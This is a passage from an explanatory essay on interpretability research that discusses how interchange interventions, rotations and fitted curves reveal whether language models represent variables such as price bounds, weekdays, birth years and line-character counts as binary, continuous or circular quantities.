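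Suppose the base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Both answers are "no". If the model stores whether the price is above the lower bound, that variable is false for the base and true for the source. Copying it into the base should change the answer to "yes", because 1.50 is also below the base's upper bound. If the model stores the midpoint of the range, copying it changes the base's midpoint from 5 to 6, and the answer should stay "no". All the algorithms Wu and colleagues considered give the right answer on every ordinary input, so only interventions like this can distinguish them.

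The researcher also has to know which part of the activations to swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that concepts are typically thought to be spread across many units, so distributed alignment search looks for directions. It rotates the layer's coordinate axes, swaps the values along some of the new axes, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the model's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. In the original version, the researcher chose how many axes to swap. Wu and colleagues' Boundless distributed alignment search learns this number too. In Alpaca, each variable it located took up 5–10% of a layer's 4,096 dimensions.

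### Four algorithms for checking a price

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms. The table gives the highest accuracy for each across the layers and tokens they searched, along with the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Variable that they tried to locate | Highest accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
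| Both boundaries | The same, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| Distance from the midpoint | The midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| Whole range | The two bounds together | 72% | 60% |

The researchers concluded that Alpaca uses true-or-false boundary checks. The two algorithms that use such checks scored at least as high as Alpaca's own 85% (a swap can occasionally correct a mistake), while the other two got less than halfway from the random baseline to 85%.

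The result is less decisive about the midpoint algorithm, which outputs yes if the price's distance from the midpoint is at most half the width of the range. This distance is a continuous variable, and it is the same for a price a dollar below the range as for one a dollar above. But Wu and colleagues tried to locate only the midpoint, not the distance. They also searched mainly from the first digit of the price onwards, although the midpoint depends only on the two bounds, which come earlier. Alpaca could have computed the midpoint at the bounds and used it later without storing it where they looked.

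The success of the boundary checks is also compatible with activations that are graded rather than binary. Suppose the swapped part of a layer holds the margin (the price minus the lower bound), and later layers check whether it is positive. Copying a margin of 6 dollars into the base then has the same effect on the answer as copying "true", so an interchange test that records only "yes" or "no" cannot distinguish a margin from a binary variable. On lists of similar length, the bracket circuit's depth channel would probably pass the same test for "nested", even though it carries a graded average. A true-or-false variable needs only one dimension, and Boundless distributed alignment search used 200 to 400, which leaves plenty of room for a margin.

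The boundary check was more stable than "nested or not", whatever form it takes in the layer. Wu and colleagues trained the lower-boundary search on a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested the same rotation on 2.51 to 5.51. Accuracy was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. The check still worked because it compares the price with the lower bound given in the instruction, whereas a fixed test for "above 5.49 dollars" would have failed on the new range. Both ranges are 3 dollars wide, so this test did not vary the width. For the two-boundary algorithm, accuracy was still 83% after they put unrelated sentences before the instruction. It was also 83% when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", although the alignment broke down in the last few layers, where the model prepares the output word.

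### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions in a layer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search may instead use any reversible function, it can perfectly align any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it. Roughly, a flexible enough function can recover both inputs from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and then produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

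Flexible functions can also find alignments in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They found nearly perfect alignments in language models with random, untrained weights. Limiting the search to straight directions may miss variables that a network uses, but removing the limit makes success meaningless. Nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow.

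This criticism applies only partly to Wu and colleagues' result because they used only rotations. They had also tested their method on a randomly initialized model of the same design as Alpaca. There it scored at most 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% on the checks with new ranges, added sentences and new answer words.

Generalization offers one reply to the dilemma. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible alignment on sentences with some names, and it failed on sentences with other names. They conclude that an alignment should work on new inputs before anyone treats it as an explanation. They also found that the success of linear alignments roughly followed the model's own performance during training. This seems to favour linear methods, but they say they cannot justify the preference formally and advise deciding case by case.

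Another reply is that the linear limit fits the findings so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. That is a reason to start with rotations, but weak evidence that large language models have no non-linear variables, since most searches have looked only for linear ones.

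Even the linear limit does not exclude every spurious result. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron whose value is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Suppose another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a researcher swaps activations along the diagonal between the gender neuron and this verb direction. The base is about a man and the source is about a woman, so the gender neuron differs by 2, while the verb direction has the same value in both. The swap then moves the base by 1 along each direction. If the base's verb direction was at −0.5 and the verb becomes plural above 0, the model now writes "the man are". Gender seems to control the number of the verb, although the model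 never uses the gender neuron to choose it.

They report finding such "parasite features" with linear maps in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. In Alpaca, the equivalent would be a direction that happens to separate prices above and below the lower bound, which the rotation combines with another direction that pushes the answer towards "yes". If both directions kept working with new ranges and extra sentences, the alignment could pass those tests. High accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that perfect agreement does not by itself show where in the network a variable is represented.

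### Choosing a grain by looking at errors

Both models seem to need only a binary variable for their final outputs. We learn more about grain from the bracket circuit because Gao and colleagues could see what its threshold applied to and how the model computed that quantity. They then chose inputs for which the signal would not track the depth of the list. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms they had thought of in advance, which they acknowledge limits what they could find.

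A graded variable is most likely to help in explaining the models' errors. An algorithm that always gives the right answer cannot explain Alpaca's mistakes, however well it matches the model elsewhere. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, swaps still agreed with the two-boundary algorithm up to 71% of the time, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may be narrowly missing the right answer. If the mistakes are mostly on prices a few cents from a bound, the margin would explain them, just as the average explains the bracket errors. A margin would not help if the mistakes are equally common far from both bounds.

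Swapping activations can test this more directly. A researcher could take a price 5 cents above the lower bound and replace the aligned part of its activations with the same part from a price 2 dollars above the bound. The boundary check is true for both prices, so if the variable is binary, the swap should change neither the answer nor the logits. If the logit of "yes" rises while the answer stays the same, the true-or-false variable is proportional to the answer, but the margin is needed for the logit. If the swap also corrects some wrong answers, the margin matters for the answer too, at least near the boundary.

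## When does a continuous or circular variable explain more?

The bracket circuit and Alpaca's price check both choose between two answers, so the graded quantity in each matters mainly near a cutoff. A fixed threshold can discard most of the information a computation uses when the task has many possible answers, such as stating a year or naming a day of the week, or when it compares quantities that change from one text to the next.

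### Moving a birth year

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions that encode quantities such as a person's year of birth. For each of six properties, they asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the activations at the end of the name and used regression to find the directions that best predicted the model's answers. Seven directions together accounted for 91% of the variation in the stated birth years.

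To test whether these directions affect the answers, the researchers pushed the activations along one direction at a time, in 80 steps, for 100 new people or places per property. They measured the effect by rank correlation, which is 1 if the stated number always rises with the push and 0 if it has no overall tendency to rise or fall. The correlation averaged 0.84 for birth years and 0.88 for elevations, but only 0.65 for populations and 0.55 for longitudes.

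Rank correlation ignores distances, so these figures can support only a claim about order. The answers for Popper suggest that the distances are uneven. Along the direction with the steadiest effect, eight equally spaced pushes gave 1902, 1929, 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968, 1968 and 2012. The year never decreases, but the steps range from 0 to 44 years. Some of this unevenness may arise only when the model picks an answer, since a year's logit can rise gradually before it becomes the highest.

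The directions also affected properties other than the ones they were labelled with. Pushing along the birth-year direction also changed the stated year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, because people born later tend to die later, but the average side effect on other properties was 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may partly use a general scale from small to large, which it converts into years or metres depending on the question.

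A later study provides evidence about distances as well as order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B simple sums about ages ("Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older") and letters of the alphabet. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages, then did the same with the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.999 for both tasks. The correlations were much lower for straight-line distances between activations, at 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

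The correlation of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks. Distances along a curve add up, so values far apart in the order are far apart on any such curve. If there were 100 values and the gaps between neighbours varied at random on each curve, from half to one and a half times the average, the distances would still have a correlation of about 0.99. The result shows that neither curve is wildly stretched relative to the other, but it doesn't show that adding a year has the same effect at 20 as at 70.

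Longitude did worst in the earlier study, perhaps partly because it has no overall order. Travelling steadily east, you cross from 180° to −180°, which counts as a large fall in a rank correlation. Days of the week and months also run in a cycle, so Sunday comes both just before Monday and six days after it.

### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They found the circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features with similar directions. A circle takes two coordinates to describe, but they treat it as one feature because no choice of axes separates it into two independent parts. The coordinates also fail Woodward's test for distinct variables because they cannot vary freely. On a circle of radius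 1, for example, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. They replaced the model's point on the circle with the point for another day and set the rest of the layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 questions right, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not show that the model can calculate with it.

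We can write a point in the plane of the circle as (*r* cos *t*, *r* sin *t*), where *r* is its distance from the centre and *t* is its angle. When Engels and colleagues varied *r* and *t* in Mistral, the results suggested that the day is encoded in the angle. If only *t* affects the output, all points on a ray from the centre have the same effect, so each ray is a level set and the proportional variable is *t*.

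This variable is coarser than the activation because it leaves out *r*, but it is still continuous. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* distinguishes two operations that together produce it, neither of which divides anything into a few discrete values. A translation describes the same states with different variables, here by replacing the two coordinates with *r* and *t*. A constructive abstraction then ignores some of the distinctions, here those in *r*.

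Thresholding the two original coordinates would discard information needed to tell the days apart. Suppose Monday is at 0° and the days are evenly spaced, about 51° apart. If we record only whether each coordinate is positive, we learn roughly which quarter of the plane the point is in. This groups Monday with Sunday, Wednesday with Thursday, and Friday with Saturday, and leaves only Tuesday by itself. The groups would also depend on where the axes happen to lie, which has nothing to do with the calendar.

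For some effects, *r* may matter as well. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." When a sentence made the two days equally likely, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it named one day with certainty, but they stayed near the angle of one of the days. If later layers use the distance from the centre as a measure of confidence, *t* alone could explain which day the model gives the highest probability, but the size of that probability would also depend on *r*. Gupta and colleagues did not set *r* to test whether this changes the probabilities.

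### Adding numbers by turning

In addition modulo 12, as on a clock face, 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers learn addition modulo *p*, and found that they convert it to rotation about a circle. In their main example, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), *p* was 113 and the transformer had one layer. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the algorithm, which has three steps:

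1. The network represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a whole number of turns divided by *p*.
2. It combines the two numbers using the identities cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right answer, and adds this to the logit of *c*.

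On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

The network uses several values of *w* at once. If *w* is 1/113 of a turn, the numbers next to the right answer are only 3.2° away from it, and their cosines are 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If *w* is 40/113 of a turn, these neighbours are 127° away and their cosines are −0.61, but two other numbers are only 3.2° away. Only the right answer has a cosine of 1 for every *w*, so adding up the cosines makes it stand out.

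Each input can take only 113 values, so a variable with 113 values for each input is enough to determine the answer. But if the values were arbitrary labels, we would need a table of 12,769 sums to describe how the network combines them. If the values are angles, one rule covers every sum, but only because distances around the circle are meaningful. So a variable can have finitely many values and still need more structure than an order.

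*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues later named this algorithm the "clock", found an alternative they called the "pizza", and showed that a network can run several algorithms in parallel. A language model may represent days on a circle without using the circle to add. Replacing Monday's point with Friday's would change the answer in the same way whether later layers computed with the circle or read off the day and looked up the result. Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 by Sheridan Feucht and others, who concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, even though it represents them on a circle.

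### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The points on the circle could belong to a continuous variable or to one with seven values. To find out which, we can move an activation gradually from Monday's angle to Tuesday's. If the output changes steadily, the exact angle matters, but if it hardly changes until about halfway and then switches, a variable with seven values explains the output almost as well as a continuous one.

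Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week clustered at seven points on a circle, with nothing between them. But when the text was "very early on Monday", Mistral's activation moved slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle can represent time continuously.

Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama's activations from one day to another by two routes. When they followed the fitted curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in order. When they followed a straight line through the middle of the circle, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. The straight route's outputs were also further from those the model normally produces, with an average distance of 0.93, compared with 0.34 for the curve (0 means they match).

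This shows that the curved route is better for steering, but it doesn't show whether the model has intermediate states between neighbouring days. The curve runs through the average activation for each day, so a route from Monday to Wednesday would pass through Tuesday even if the model had only seven states. Wurgaft and colleagues also averaged the outputs over 16 prompts, and an average can change smoothly even if the output for each prompt switches abruptly at a different point.

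Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps between days more directly. When they moved activations around the same kind of curve at layer 2 of Llama, the outputs changed little near each day and rapidly in between. At layer 28, the outputs changed more smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found at that layer. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to how much computation follows each layer. Changes at layer 28 pass almost directly to the logits, whereas the layers after layer 2 can suppress small differences near a day and amplify those in between.

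They also looked for something that the gaps between days might represent. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day. If the circle were a continuous timeline, the predicted time should have become much later, but it changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

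Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same sentence and found that the preceding words mostly shifted all seven points in the same way. After they subtracted this shared shift, the points formed seven clusters again, although activations on ordinary web text had at first seemed to fill the gaps between clusters. A boundary fixed in the layer would often misclassify days, because a day's identity depends on its position relative to a centre that moves with the context.

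These results favour seven values for explaining what early activations do on ordinary text. At layer 28, the exact angle still affects the probabilities when a researcher sets it, even if in-between angles rarely occur naturally. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the steps at layer 2 come partly from the weekday words in the output, although a weaker pattern remained when they excluded those words. They also note that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

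### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters so far in a line of text. A model that continues a text with lines of limited width has to predict when each line will end, so it must keep track of this number, although its input consists of tokens, not characters. Anthropic first published this study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2025.

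In one prompt, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. It should do so whenever the line already has more than 40 characters, so "more than 40" is a proportional cause of the line break for this prompt. The table shows how the cutoff changes.

| Line width | Characters needed next | Break if the line already has more than |
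|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 80 | 10 | 70 |

As with the number of open brackets, no single threshold on the count works for every text, but the count itself does when combined with the line width and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, most of which fits into six dimensions. When they replaced the activation's position in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. A straight-line fit to early activations still explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, so a good fit of this kind doesn't show that the count increases along a single direction. The seven directions that predicted birth years so well could similarly contain a curve. Pushing along one direction at a time would then move the activation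 off the curve, which may be one reason for the uneven steps.

A straight line would also work badly for the next step, in which attention heads compare the count with the line width by multiplying them as vectors. If both lie on a single straight line, this just multiplies two numbers. A count of 45 with a width of 50 gives 2,250, while a count of 30 with a width of 80 gives 2,400, although the second line of text has far more room left. On a curve, a head can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger width. The product is then highest when the text line is nearly full, whatever its width.

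One such head isn't enough because its response rises and then falls, so it responds about equally when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. Several heads with different rotations together distinguish these cases. The model then represents the space remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The final decision is still a threshold on the difference between these two graded quantities.

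The account also predicted a mistake. Some of the heads that count from the last line break attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted these heads' attention and the prediction of the line break.

### One curve or ten features?

A sceptic can reply that the curve is unnecessary. Gurnee and colleagues first found ten features in a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. The ranges overlap and together cover the curve. The features reappeared in dictionaries of different sizes, so they aren't just an accident of one training run. Perhaps the model has only these ten features, and researchers draw the curve through them.

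This reply doesn't support reducing the features to on and off. If features for 35–55 and 45–65 are both on, the count is somewhere from 45 to 55, and we need their strengths to say where. Ten overlapping ranges in a row produce at most 19 combinations of on and off, which divide 150 counts into groups of about eight. An error of a few characters can break a line at the wrong word. With strengths included, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction.

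Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions and call them dual. They say they probably could not have found the curve without the features, but that stopping at the features imposes a "complexity tax", because a single rotation of the curve becomes a long list of interactions between pairs of features. If the two descriptions made exactly the same predictions, Woodward's standard would not favor either, and the curve's only advantage would be simplicity.

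The descriptions in terms of separate features and one continuous variable differ over which variables can change separately. On ordinary text, a line cannot have about 20 characters and about 120 at once, so the features for those counts should not both be strongly active. This suggests that they are parts of one variable. By contrast, in a task where a model learns positions on a grid from its prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues could change the horizontal position with little effect on the vertical one, and vice versa, so those coordinates count as two variables.

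Wurgaft and colleagues propose that positions along such curves and surfaces are the right units for causal analysis. Fitting these curves and surfaces to natural activations would rule out many of the artificial alignments that an unrestricted search can find. But the fit's reliability depends on the data. The 150 counts provide many points along the curve, but with only seven days, the researcher's fitting method determines the curve's shape between them.

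Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a quantity that is itself continuous, the position of a car in a simulated valley. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame, then moved its activations from one car position to another. The pictures showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when the activations followed the fitted curve, but when they followed a straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped. The pictures are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between activation distances and output distances, because in this experiment the researchers calculated the output probabilities from distances between activations.

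Holding out some values could help decide between the descriptions. A researcher could fit the curve for ages without any questions whose answer is between 40 and 49, then move the activation to where 45 should be. If the model answers 45, and answers 44 and 46 at points on either side, the curve has predicted states that weren't used to fit it. If the answer stays at 39 and then jumps to 50, the curve merely connects separate states. The researcher should test an early layer as well as a late one and report each prompt separately, because late layers and averages can both make jumps look smooth.
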